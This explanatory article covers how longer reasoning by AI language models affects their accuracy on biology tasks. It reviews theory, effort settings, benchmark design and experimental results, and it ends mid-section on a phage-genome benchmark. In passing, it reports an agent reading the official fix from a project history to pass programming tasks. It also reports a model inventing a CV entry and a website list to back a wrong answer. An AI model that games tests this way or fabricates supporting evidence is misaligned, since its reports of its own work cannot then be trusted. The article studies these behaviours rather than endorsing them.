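# How longer reasoning by AI models affects their work in biology

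## What extended reasoning is and how its effect is measured

Extended reasoning is the practice of having an AI language model write out intermediate work, often pages of it, before it gives an answer. This text is called a reasoning trace. Writing it uses test-time compute, the computation a model performs while answering a question rather than during training. Researchers now use and test such models on biology exam questions, DNA and protein sequences, datasets and experimental plans. A longer trace substantially raises the share of correct answers on some of these tasks but mostly adds to the computing cost on others. Distinguishing these cases takes care because the models that reason longest also tend to be the newest and often have the best tools.

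### How writing more lets a model compute more

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text as tokens, short pieces of text that are often parts of words. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes how a transformer writes. The model takes in all the text so far, outputs one new token, appends that token to its input and repeats the process. A 500-token answer therefore takes 500 passes through the model. The model can read what it wrote in earlier passes, so the text also serves as a notepad.

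A single pass does a fixed amount of step-by-step work, because the input goes through a stack of layers and the designers fix the number of layers (the model's depth) before training. A layer can do many things at once, but when each step of a calculation needs the result of the previous one, the number of layers limits how many steps the model can complete in a pass. Cloning questions often require such calculations. For example, someone might cut a plasmid, a small ring of DNA, with one enzyme, join in a new fragment, cut the product with a second enzyme and measure the pieces. A model that must state the lengths immediately has to work through all these steps in one pass, but if it can first write down the intermediate product, it can read that back and continue with all its layers available again.

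Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved a formal version of this intuition in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*. A transformer's depth limits how many serial computations it can do before answering, and writing *T* intermediate tokens raises that limit to *T*. A transformer of constant depth and constant numerical precision that answers at once can solve only problems in the class AC⁰, roughly those that circuits of fixed depth can solve. With *T* intermediate tokens, and internal vectors whose size grows with the logarithm of the input's length, it can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) of size *T* can solve. Li and colleagues also trained transformers on four problems. Models that answered directly needed little depth for modular addition, which is easy to compute in parallel, but they either needed enormous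 depth or failed at composing permutations, squaring repeatedly and evaluating a circuit. Shallow models solved these three problems when they could write out the steps.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a few extra reasoning steps are not enough for some problems. If the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, a transformer still cannot, under standard assumptions, tell whether a directed network contains a path from one point to another.

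These results concern what a transformer of a given shape could compute with the right parameters. Only testing can show whether a real model has learned to do it. A reasoning trace also adds steps but no facts, so it can help when the model already has the information and must work to use it (a compute-limited question), but not when the information is in neither the model nor the material at hand (an information-limited question).

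### From a prompt to a setting

According to Scientific American's *Do Chatbots Just Need More Time to ‘Think’?*, Google researchers described chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. In this method, the user asks a model to show its intermediate steps. Even the instruction "let's think step by step" helped. Developers then began to train models to do this with reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that strengthens whatever led to a good result. *Toward large reasoning models* (Xu, Hao and colleagues, 2025) singles out OpenAI's o1 series, which appeared in 2024, as the milestone. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed in 2025 with R1, whose reasoning traces can grow much longer during this training, as *Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (Balachandran, Chen and colleagues) notes. By 2026 customers could choose how much a model reasoned. OpenAI's developer guide lists reasoning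 efforts from "none" up to "max", though its newest models do not accept "none".

### Ways of varying the amount of reasoning

The computer scientist Jacob Andreas told Scientific American that the techniques all use extra computation but "share basically no other technical features". In reported results, "more reasoning" may therefore refer to any of them.

The most common control is a reasoning effort setting, which makes the same model reason for less or more time. Developers implement it in different ways. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) lists several methods. For example, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss was trained to follow effort keywords, while the training of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, penalised runs that went over a token budget. Anthropic's guide to the setting on its Claude models, *Effort*, calls it "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget".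 At low effort, Claude still reasons about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at higher effort. It also makes fewer and terser tool calls, so the setting changes more than the length of the reasoning trace.

A hard cap on tokens is a cruder control. OpenAI warns that a model can hit the cap while still reasoning and return no visible answer, and suggests leaving room for at least 25,000 tokens at first. An experiment with a tight cap may therefore record an unfinished answer as a wrong one. Experimenters can also intervene during the run. The software for Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, enforces a token budget by interrupting the reasoning and making the model answer. To lengthen the reasoning instead, experimenters can suppress the marker that ends the trace, which forces the model to keep writing.

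All these methods change the length of one trace, which is sequential scaling. Parallel scaling spends the compute on many separate attempts and then combines or ranks them, so the result depends heavily on how the final answer is chosen. Balachandran and colleagues ran GPT-4o, an older model without reasoning training, five times on GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. It averaged 48.1%, but at least one of its five answers was right on 74.2% of the questions. Blind guessing would do about as well on that second measure, because with four options, five guesses include the right one with probability 1 − (3/4)⁵, or about 76%. Picking the best of several answers this way also requires the answer key, and without it the gain can be much smaller. In *InfoOrgBench* (2026), a test of organising scattered information, a majority vote over three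 runs added 0.5 points, while picking the best run with the key added 4.5.

OpenAI also sells a "pro" mode, which is separate from the effort setting, and says only that it does more model work. Scores from pro mode should be listed in a separate column.

An agent is a model that works in a loop, running code or using tools and acting on the results. It can use more compute by taking more turns as well as by reasoning longer within each one, and changing the reasoning effort can also change the number of turns. On software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, Sun and colleagues found that it averaged 14.7 model calls per run at low effort and 28.4 at "xhigh" (extra high). The smaller GPT-5.6 Luna made 21.5 calls per task with reasoning switched off, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost more than four times as much.

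### What a fair comparison needs

To measure the effect of longer reasoning, an experimenter has to vary only the reasoning. Sun and colleagues did roughly this for eight models, keeping the tasks, prompts and agent software fixed within each comparison.

Measuring the effect of longer reasoning requires comparing the same model at different reasoning lengths. In tests by Balachandran and colleagues, o1 scored 76.7% on GPQA, nearly 29 points above GPT-4o, but the two models also differed in their training. Training on long reasoning can improve a model in ways that have little to do with how long it then reasons. *First Try Matters* (2025) trained models on reasoning traces with different amounts of rechecking. More rechecking in the training data raised the accuracy of the models' first answers by 3.75 points on average, while the further rechecking they did after that answer added about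 0.3 points.

GeneBench-Pro is a set of 129 problems in which an agent analyses messy genetic and biomedical data. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort solves nearly six times as many of them as the older GPT-5.2, using about two-thirds of the tokens. Longer reasoning cannot explain that gap, since the better model reasoned less. Comparing the same model at different effort settings does show the effect of effort. GPT-5.6 Sol has a single-digit pass rate at its lowest effort and 28.7% at its highest. Similarly, the small 4B version of Qwen3 scores 41.7 on graduate-level science with reasoning off and 55.9 with it on, according to figures cited in *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design.

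Comparing different models can show an apparent effect that reasoning did not cause. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026), a study of conversational behaviour, found that separately trained reasoning models scored clearly worse than chat models on a measure of warmth and restraint. But switching reasoning on and off within 11 models produced no significant drop in that score for any of them.

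The tools must also be the same at each effort level, but this does not fully control for their effect, because a model may use the same tools differently at high effort. Some of the programming tasks in Sun and colleagues' study came with a project history that contained the official fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and on 75.0% at xhigh. When the experimenters removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at xhigh fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. Biology questions drawn from published papers carry the same risk whenever the model can search the web, because it may find the published answer.

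Testing a model at one effort level doesn't show how its performance changes with effort. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 shows scores across levels. Its August 2026 update measures capabilities at maximum effort but safety at the lowest setting in use. Each choice is sensible for its purpose, but the two sets of results describe the model at different effort settings.

Scores also vary by chance, so a difference of a few tasks between two single runs is weak evidence that longer reasoning helped or hurt. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, raising GPT-5.6 Sol from high to xhigh made it solve five new tasks and lose eight it had solved before. The net loss may not be damage from overlong reasoning, because each task ran only once per level, and when Sun and colleagues repeated runs on another benchmark, such reversals occurred about as often as expected by chance. *InfoOrgBench*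 reports a similar result for GPT-5.6 Terra. High effort changed the mean score by −1.0 points (95% confidence interval −3.0 to +0.7), and individual tasks changed no more than they did between identical runs.

Finally, the experimenter has to count tokens, because the names of effort settings don't have a common meaning across models. In *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026), a study of a language task, no model reasoned less as its effort setting rose, but Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 1,076 reasoning tokens per trial at "max" while GPT-5.2 averaged 7,611 at "xhigh". Anthropic says that even Sonnet 5 and Sonnet 5.5 do different amounts of thinking at the same level. Tokens are a decent common unit. *LiveK12Bench* (2026) notes that each token takes one pass through the model, and that differences in how models split text into tokens change the count for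 the same prompt by less than 9%. The count must include the hidden reasoning trace, which is most of the total. *The Reasoning Tax* (2026) puts the median share of cost that goes to reasoning at 94.7%.

### Five kinds of biology task

Biology tasks draw on quite different abilities, so a result on one kind of task is weak evidence about performance on another. The five kinds below also differ in how reliably anyone can judge whether an answer is right.

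| Kind of task | Example | How graders check an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | Name the enzyme that a drug blocks | They compare it with an answer key. |
| Interpreting sequences | Find the protein-coding stretch in a piece of DNA | They compare it with what a program computes, or with a database or past experiment. |
| Analysing data | Estimate a gene variant's effect from a raw dataset | They compare the final result with a reference value or a published conclusion. |
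| Reading laboratory evidence and choosing experiments | Adapt a protocol to a smaller sample | They score it against experts' reference answers or requirements, or against the result of an experiment. |
| Open research | Propose a drug target that nobody has tried | They run new experiments, usually in a wet lab, where people work with physical samples. |

Benchmarks often cover more than one of these categories. The *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes LAB-Bench2 as having 2,457 questions that range from scientific knowledge and literature to protocols and sequences, so an overall score combines several categories. BixBench, which the same report uses, covers only data analysis, with 205 open-ended questions from 61 scenarios.

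Answer keys for data analysis can be unreliable, because two competent analysts can choose different cut-offs for the same real dataset and get different numbers. A grader may then mark a defensible choice wrong. Li and Ho (2026) avoid this in *GeneBench-Pro* by simulating all their data, so they know what the data can support. They also check that reasonable variations in the analysis still pass and that plausible mistakes fail. The drawback is that no real organism produced the data. Benchmarks built on published studies can use real data, but those data may not settle the answer. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) examined 193 questions that another benchmark, BAISBench, had taken from the conclusions of 41 single-cell studies, and found that a single reference statistic from the supplied data could decide only 22 of them.

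Tests of laboratory work measure the outcome of interest less directly. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) sets 149 tasks on modifying wet-lab protocols, but its scores do not directly measure whether the modified experiment would work better in the lab. In open research, only an experiment can show whether a model's proposal works. Each experiment can take weeks and use real materials, so it is slow and expensive to test several runs of the same model at several effort levels, as a fair comparison would require.

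## Why more reasoning helps with some questions and not others

A model that reasons without search or other tools can use only the prompt and what it learned in training. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (Zhao, Hooi and Ng, 2025) derives a mathematical limit from this and tests whether it constrains real models. Other experiments show how reasoning can recover facts that a model has stored but cannot state immediately, and how it can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Nearly all of this work tested models on general knowledge, mathematics or logic, so applying it to biology takes some extrapolation.

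### The limit on what reasoning can add

Zhao and colleagues start with arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from general patterns, such as someone's birthday or the catalogue number of a mouse strain. When a model reasons about a question on such a fact, its parameters stay fixed, and each new piece of text depends only on those parameters and the text so far. The correct answer can therefore affect the reasoning trace only through whatever training left in the parameters.

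Information theory measures how much one quantity reveals about another as their mutual information, written I. The usual unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to halve a set of equally likely candidates. By a standard theorem, the data processing inequality, processing something cannot add information about where it came from. For a reasoning model this means

I(A; final answer) ≤ I(A; reasoning trace) ≤ I(A; trained model).

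The limit applies to parallel scaling as well, because separate attempts all come from the same parameters.

Fano's inequality, another standard result, turns this into a minimum error rate. If there are m equally likely candidates and the trained model holds I bits of information about the right one, then

error ≥ 1 − (I + log 2) / log m,

where a declined question counts as an error.

For example, suppose the right answer is one of the roughly 20,000 human protein-coding genes, all equally likely beforehand. In bits, log m is about 14.3 and log 2 is 1. If the model has no information about the answer, its error rate is at least 1 − 1/14.3, or 93%. If it has 8 bits, its error rate is at least 1 − 9/14.3, or 37%. The formula does not include the length of the reasoning trace, so reasoning ten times as long does not change either minimum.

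The bound is loose, and actual error rates can be much higher. A model with no information would have to guess and would be wrong 99.995% of the time. With an average of 8 bits per question, the error rate depends on how the information is spread across questions. If it narrows every search by a factor of 256, about 78 genes remain, and a guess among them is wrong about 99% of the time. If the model instead knows the full answer to 56% of the questions and nothing about the rest, it still has 8 bits on average but is wrong only about 44% of the time.

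Real candidates are rarely equally likely, which makes guessing easier. Someone asked to name a mutated gene in an unknown human tumour has a far better than one in 20,000 chance of being right if they say TP53, the gene most often mutated in human cancers. Zhao and colleagues give a version of the bound for such cases that depends on the actual uncertainty about the answer as well as the number of candidates.

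More importantly, the bound does not limit reasoning when the answer follows from general principles or from data in the prompt. A model that has learned the genetic code can translate a DNA sequence that nobody has published. The question is compute-limited because the model already has the information it needs. Many biology questions depend on both specific facts and reasoning. To predict what a mutation does to a protein, a model needs facts about that protein and has to work out what follows from them. Longer reasoning can help with the second step, but it cannot supply missing facts.

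### Fourteen models on factual questions

Zhao and colleagues gave 14 reasoning models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, questions from three benchmarks to answer without tools. Most questions in SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric call for a single fact, while those in FRAMES require combining several. To count wrong answers and declined questions separately, the researchers told most of the models to answer only when sure and otherwise to say "I don't know". They varied how long the models reasoned through effort settings and token budgets or, for some open models, by adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop.

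Accuracy mostly stayed flat. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its highest setting as at its lowest, but its accuracy barely changed on any of the benchmarks. On FRAMES, GPT-5 gained a few points between low and medium effort but nothing more at high effort. The main exceptions were the two Gemini 2.5 models, whose accuracy on SimpleQA rose by over 6 points as the reasoning budget grew from 256 to 1,024 tokens. However, Zhao and colleagues found that the smallest budgets had often cut the reasoning off early.

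Several models also hallucinated more when they reasoned for longer. The hallucination rate is the share of all questions that a model answers wrongly rather than declining. Between the shortest and longest reasoning on SimpleQA, it rose by 9 percentage points for GPT-5, 12 for o3-mini, over 15 for GPT-5 mini and 25 for gpt-oss-20b. For gpt-oss-20b, 95.0% of the new hallucinations were on questions it had declined at lower effort. Grok-3 mini hallucinated less at higher effort, mostly because it declined questions it had previously answered wrongly. Of the SimpleQA questions where higher effort removed a hallucination, it declined 93.1% and answered the rest correctly.

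Longer reasoning therefore changed how readily these models answered more than it changed which facts they could recall. A model's accuracy score can stay the same while it makes more false statements, which matters to anyone asking about an obscure gene or strain. By contrast, taking a majority vote over 15 separate attempts lowered the hallucination rate of all five models the researchers tested this way, mostly because the majority answer was more often "I don't know". Voting rarely improved accuracy much.

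Zhao and colleagues read gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces to find out why it answered more often. In one example, the model was asked when the computer scientist John Mylopoulos became a fellow of an AI society. At high effort, it first wrote "maybe in 2005". It then invented support for that date, including a CV entry and a list on the society's website that it could not have looked up, and ended up "fairly sure". The correct year was 1993. The researchers compare this to confirmation bias, people's tendency to favour evidence for what they already believe. In the same way, a model that has tentatively named the wrong gene could invent convincing binding partners and mouse studies to support its answer.

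They also measured how far into the trace the final wrong answer first appeared. On SimpleQA, this was 45.7% of the way through at low effort and 17.2% at high effort. This is weaker evidence than it seems because the high-effort traces were more than eight times as long, so the wrong answer probably appeared later in tokens. The percentages mainly show how much the model wrote after first giving that answer.

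### Recovering facts that the model has stored

Turning reasoning on had a much larger effect than extending it. GPT-5 answered 20.1% of SimpleQA questions correctly with almost no reasoning and 41.4% at low effort, where it used about 480 reasoning tokens. This is consistent with the information limit if GPT-5 had stored many facts that it could not produce immediately. Two small Qwen3 models scored under 5% with or without reasoning, perhaps because they had never stored the facts.

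*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation by measuring storage and recall separately for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. A fact counted as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as recalled if the model could also answer four separate questions about it, two of them in reverse. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but without reasoning they failed to recall roughly a quarter to a third. In models trained to reason, turning reasoning on recovered 40–65% of the facts that they had stored but could not otherwise recall, and at most 20% of the facts that they had not stored.

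Reasoning helped most with rare facts and reversed questions. For example, a model may be able to name the enzyme that a little-known drug blocks without reasoning, but need to reason to name the drug when given the enzyme. However, models may have stored a much smaller share of specialist biology than of Wikipedia, which would leave less for reasoning to recover.

Reasoning can help a model recall a single fact, even though there are no steps to work through. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) found two reasons for this. The first is the extra computation. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning traces with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. This meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on a corrected version of SimpleQA. A single "Let me think." helped less, so the length itself mattered. But on that benchmark the benefit stopped growing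 at about 2,000 tokens and then shrank, and filler never matched real reasoning.

The content of the reasoning trace helps too. When Gemini answered a question about the tenth king of Nepal, it first listed the earlier kings, which made the tenth easier to produce. Gekhman and colleagues extracted related facts like these from the traces, removed any that gave away the answer, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning switched off. This recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. In biology, listing the other members of a protein family might help a model recall the one it was asked about.

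False facts in the reasoning trace can also mislead the model. The researchers used web search to check the facts in each trace. Traces with only correct facts led to a right answer 41.4% of the time, compared with 26.4% for traces with at least one false fact. Hard questions could produce both false facts and wrong answers, so the researchers also compared traces for the same question and found a smaller gap. It therefore makes sense to check the facts in a trace as well as the final answer.

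### Questions where the information is available

If a model is limited by missing information, longer reasoning should help more once the model can look things up. Zhao and colleagues tested this with GPT-5 mini on 200 questions that require finding obscure, scattered information. With a search tool, more test-time compute raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut hallucinations from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without the tool, accuracy stayed the same even with nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens, and hallucinations rose by over 10 percentage points. Some of the gain with search may have come from searching more at higher effort rather than from reasoning more about the results.

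Logic puzzles show the effect of reasoning more cleanly, because the prompt contains everything the model needs. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on chains of statements about what is in front of or behind what. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised accuracy by 20.6 points, and medium and high effort kept overall performance nearly perfect at chain lengths up to 1,024. At length 2,048, high-effort accuracy was 94.0% on the original prompts and 65.0% on logically equivalent ones. More reasoning let the model solve longer problems reliably, but only up to a certain length. The same should be true of predicting the fragments from a series of enzyme cuts or tracing a gene through a large family tree.

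Images are a harder case because a model can fail to extract an answer that is in the picture. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests careful looking. Raising GPT-5.5 from no reasoning to its "xhigh" setting increased its accuracy on the test from 2.4% to 10.6%, or about seven more right answers out of 85, but cost nearly 100 times as much per question. The models had plenty of reasoning steps but failed to get the right details from the images. If a model misreads a faint band on a gel or miscounts cells in a micrograph, more written reasoning will mostly build on the same mistake. Zooming in or running image-analysis software would be more likely to help.

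### Distractions, familiar problems and misleading patterns

In the cases so far, unhelpful reasoning has mainly wasted tokens and led to more wrong guesses. It can also make a model get questions wrong that it would otherwise get right. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) built tasks to look for this effect and varied reasoning length in two ways. In the controlled version, they told the model how much to reason, using a token budget or an effort setting. In the natural version, they let the model decide, collected five responses to each question and compared the shortest with the longest.

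In their simplest task, they told the model that it had, for example, an apple and an orange, and asked how many fruits it had. The answer was always two, but the prompt also contained one to five irrelevant statements about probabilities. Claude Opus 4 got nearly 100% right with little or no reasoning and 85–90% with long reasoning. When the distractions were snippets of computer code, its accuracy fell to about 80%. In the reasoning traces, models sometimes reached the simple answer and then returned to the irrelevant material, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt. The probability statements affected OpenAI's o3 less, and with the code its accuracy improved as it reasoned more.

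The closest biological equivalent is a question with a lot of surrounding material, such as a spreadsheet with many irrelevant columns or several loosely related papers. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) found a similar problem in more realistic tasks. Longer reasoning traces correlated with higher accuracy on two of four benchmarks when there were no distractors, but with lower accuracy on all four when distractors were chosen to be hard to ignore.

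Models can also mistake an easy question for a famous hard one. Gema and colleagues wrote a question that mentioned the chance of two people in a room sharing a birthday but asked only how many rooms there were. Models often recognised the birthday paradox and began its standard solution. Claude Opus 4 and DeepSeek R1 did worse on such questions the more they were told to reason. The clearest sign of this mistake in o3 was that adding irrelevant puzzles improved its accuracy, probably because they made the paradox harder to recognise. A textbook genetics problem with one changed condition could cause the same mistake. If the question states that two genes are close together on a chromosome, a model that recognises the standard two-gene cross may still give the 9:3:3:1 ratio, which holds only when the genes are inherited independently.

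A third task asked models to predict students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study were the best predictor, with a correlation of 0.73 with the actual grades. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study time and more on sleep and stress, which sound relevant but were poor predictors in this dataset, and its errors grew. Several other models showed no clear trend, and Qwen3-32B improved. Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely fixed the problem. This suggests that longer reasoning is a risk when a model has to guess which features matter, for instance which properties of a DNA variant make it harmful. In such cases, adding a few examples with measured outcomes to the prompt may help more than a higher effort setting.

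Gema and colleagues had to design these tasks specially. Longer reasoning did no harm on standard arithmetic benchmarks. The models they tested date from 2025 and differed in how they failed, so there is little reason to expect a newer model to have exactly the same weaknesses.

### Why long traces often end in wrong answers

Researchers have often noticed that wrong answers come with longer reasoning traces. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports this and also finds that accuracy commonly rises with trace length at first, then falls. This pattern alone does not show that models should stop sooner.

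Longer reasoning can go with lower accuracy even when it helps, because hard questions lead to both longer traces and more errors. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens on easy questions and gets 95% of them right, and writes 10,000 tokens on hard questions and gets 40% right. Accuracy falls sharply as length increases, yet cutting the long traces to 1,000 tokens might reduce accuracy on the hard questions to 10%. *ThinknCheck* (2026) found that accuracy rose and then fell as traces got longer in a small model that checks claims against documents, but notes that length was not the cause, because longer traces went with harder cases that needed more evidence. Sorting a model's biology answers by length can mislead in the same way, since a question about combining three experiments will need more text than one about a single enzyme.

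One remedy is to compare several traces for the same question. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from ten models, using competition mathematics and the hardest part of GPQA, a graduate-level science benchmark. For most models, shorter traces for the same question were more often right. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) found that this depends on how hard the question is for the model. Length made little difference on questions that the model almost always or almost never got right. On questions it sometimes got right, accuracy was highest at or slightly below the average length of the correct traces, and lower for much shorter or longer traces.

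This removes the effect of difficulty, but mistakes can still cause longer responses, because a model that makes an early mistake may write more while trying to recover. Gema and colleagues' natural version has this weakness, and its results sometimes differed from those of the controlled version. With five distracting statements, DeepSeek R1's accuracy in the natural version fell from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest. That fall did not appear in the controlled version, where the researchers set the budget.

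Comparing the same model at different effort settings avoids this problem. *CLASHarness* (2026) did this with ten models on computer-use tasks. Going from low to high effort raised Claude Sonnet 5's pass rate by 7.0 percentage points and made no significant difference to several other models. Gemini 3.5 Flash's pass rate fell by 10.5 points. At high effort it failed 63 tasks that it had passed at low effort and passed no new ones, which is too lopsided to be chance. But each run was limited to 20 steps, and models tended to take more steps at higher effort, so Gemini may have run out of steps before finishing. A limit on the number of commands in a biological data analysis could have the same effect.

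Whether more reasoning helps with a question can also depend on the model and what it has learned to do with the extra time. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) tests the scientific judgment of agents that run experiments, and its main hypotheses about reasoning effort were set before the final test. The Claude 5.5 models improved steeply with more reasoning, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not, and Qwen3.8 scored poorly despite reasoning at length.

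### Repeated revision and abandoned lines of thought

Some experiments change the reasoning trace, which gives more direct evidence about what in a long trace makes answers worse. The simplest method is to make a model reconsider. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, added "Wait" each time a model tried to finish a problem from a mathematics competition. The answer usually stayed the same. DeepSeek-V3 kept its answer 85% of the time after the first "Wait" and 98.3% after the second. When an answer changed, it could become right or wrong. One model comparing 9.11 with 9.8 first gave the wrong answer, then corrected it, then returned to the wrong one.

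Wu also found that an apparent benefit of longer reasoning in earlier work came mostly from tests where experimenters had cut traces short and made models answer before they had finished reasoning. Such results show that too little reasoning is harmful, but not that reasoning beyond the model's usual length will help.

*Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) offers a statistical explanation for the rise and fall in accuracy. Forcing a model to keep reasoning makes its answers more varied. At first, this gives it a better chance of reaching a right answer it would otherwise have missed, but with too much variety, more of its answers are wrong. Repeatedly prompting a model to reconsider a multiple-choice biology question should therefore be a poor substitute for giving it new evidence, since its first choice may have been right.

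Earlier attempts can also interfere with later ones, because the model continues to read them. Feng and colleagues measured the share of steps in each trace that belonged to lines of thought the model had abandoned. In all ten models, this share predicted errors more consistently than length did. They then took traces of mathematics problems that had ended in wrong answers and found where a failed line of thought began. They had the model continue with the failed attempt left in, deleted, or replaced by a short summary. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer in each condition.

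| Model and failed attempt | Kept | Deleted | Summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, first | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek R1, last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b, first | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b, last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed attempt raised accuracy by about 8 to 14 points, even though the model had already given up on it. This is good evidence that abandoned work lowers accuracy, though the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary traces, since the researchers chose only traces that had gone wrong. Metel, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Long, but Short*, got a similar benefit automatically in two small models. They limited the model's working memory to the first line of thought and the shortest revision so far, and accuracy then held up over many more rounds of revision.

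In biology, an agent's earlier mistakes should matter most in long data analyses, where errors can build up from one decision to the next. An agent may try one way of normalising the data, then drop it and try another, but the first approach stays in its context along with any wrong conclusions drawn from it. Restarting from the last sound step, with a short note of what failed, may work better than asking the agent to keep thinking.

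## Effects on exam questions and biological sequences

### Biology questions in GPQA

In 2025, reasoning models seemed much better at graduate-level physics than at biology. Balachandran and colleagues at Microsoft tested five of them on GPQA Diamond, the 198 GPQA questions that experts agreed on and most non-experts got wrong. According to the team's summary, *Eureka Inference-Time Scaling Insights*, all five scored above 90% in physics and more than 25 points lower in biology and chemistry, which puts their biology scores below 75%.

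The overall scores give a rough check on this. The best three models, o1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each got 76–78% of the 198 questions right, and 86 of those questions are on physics. A model that scores 77% overall and 90% in physics must have got about two-thirds of the other 112 right.

But only 19 of the remaining questions are on biology, while 93 are on chemistry. Each biology question is worth more than 5 percentage points, and a score of 65% on 19 questions has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 43% to 82%. Balachandran and colleagues ran every model five times, which shows how consistently each model answers but doesn't add biology questions. The evidence that the models lagged is therefore much stronger for chemistry than for biology.

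The reasoning models outperformed conventional models by a smaller margin in biology and chemistry than in physics. But the two types of model also differed in their training, so the gap between subjects doesn't measure how much reasoning helped.

Balachandran and colleagues suggest that many physics questions come down to a series of simple mathematical steps, while biology and chemistry questions depend more on knowledge or on field-specific steps, such as breaking down a reaction. A later paper, *Theoria* (2026), gives some support to both parts of this explanation. It describes a system that certifies an answer only if it can turn the reasoning into steps that a judge can check. On 65 GPQA Diamond questions, the system certified all 7 answers in general physics but only 7 of 22 in organic chemistry. Chemistry answers therefore seem harder to break into explicit steps, though this is only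 indirect evidence about biology.

*Divergence Decoding* (2026) combined the same reasoning model with a different specialist model for each science. On GPQA Diamond, each pair did better than either of its models alone, which suggests that the reasoning model lacked some specialist knowledge. But the gains appeared across the sciences, so they don't explain why biology in particular would lag.

Reasoning can help models answer questions that depend on knowledge. Zhao and colleagues found that turning reasoning on raised GPT-5's accuracy by 50.3 points on questions that combine several facts, more than twice the gain on single-fact questions. Reasoning should therefore help more with biology questions that combine several learned facts than with those that ask for one.

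Another possible cause is the models' training data. *BioAlchemy* (2026) found that the biology questions in existing training sets for reasoning cover a different mix of topics from the biology literature. There is also some evidence that reasoning can help in biology as it does in other sciences. In *When to Think and When to Look* (2025), a study of models that read both images and text, the "thinking" versions of some small and medium models did better than the ordinary versions in biology, physics, chemistry and mathematics, but showed no systematic benefit in literature, history and music.

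### GPQA scores in 2026

Newer models score so close to the maximum that Vals AI no longer adds models to its *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard. As of September 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 95.45%. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* lists GPT-6 Astra at 96.3% with xhigh effort and 96.1% with max effort, a difference of less than half a question.

Neither company splits its scores by subject, but GPT-6 Astra's 96.3% means about seven wrong answers out of 198. Even if all seven were in chemistry or biology, it would still score about 93% on the two subjects combined. Its score in biology alone is less certain. If all seven errors were among the 19 biology questions, that score would be 63%, which is unlikely but consistent with the overall score.

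Some of the remaining answers marked wrong may be correct. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six of 165 GPQA Diamond questions on which stronger models tended to agree on an answer other than the official one. The official answers could be wrong, or the incorrect options could be misleading the models, as the question writers intended. Either way, GPQA no longer distinguishes well between the best models or between effort levels. Wang, Lin and colleagues at OpenAI built a newer test, *FrontierScience*, which has olympiad problems and open-ended research problems in biology, chemistry and physics.

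Vals AI's results also show how the gain from a better model compares with the gain from longer reasoning. Without thinking, the newer Claude Opus 4.5 scored 79.6%, 12 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 67.4%. Switching on thinking raised Opus 4.5's score by another 6 points, to 85.9%. The gain from thinking ranged from 4 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 23 points for Grok 4 Fast. The full effect of reasoning is larger than these gains because Vals AI told every model to reason step by step, even with thinking switched off.

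Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 81.6% without thinking and 76.5% with it, but it used about 6,300 tokens per question in both modes, so longer reasoning can't have caused the drop.

### Reading raw virus genomes

GPQA's questions are written in ordinary language. DNA sequences are very different, and general-purpose language models have had little training in reading them. In *PhageBench*, Hou, Long and colleagues (2026) gave such models DNA from bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. The sequences averaged about 28,000 letters, with a maximum of 50,000.

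The benchmark has five multiple-choice tasks, with 1,000 to 1,200 questions each. A model has to decide whether a sequence comes from a phage, whether bacterial DNA has contaminated it, and how complete the genome is. It also has to identify the phage's host and its lifestyle, which is temperate if the phage can insert its DNA into the host's genome and virulent if it can't.

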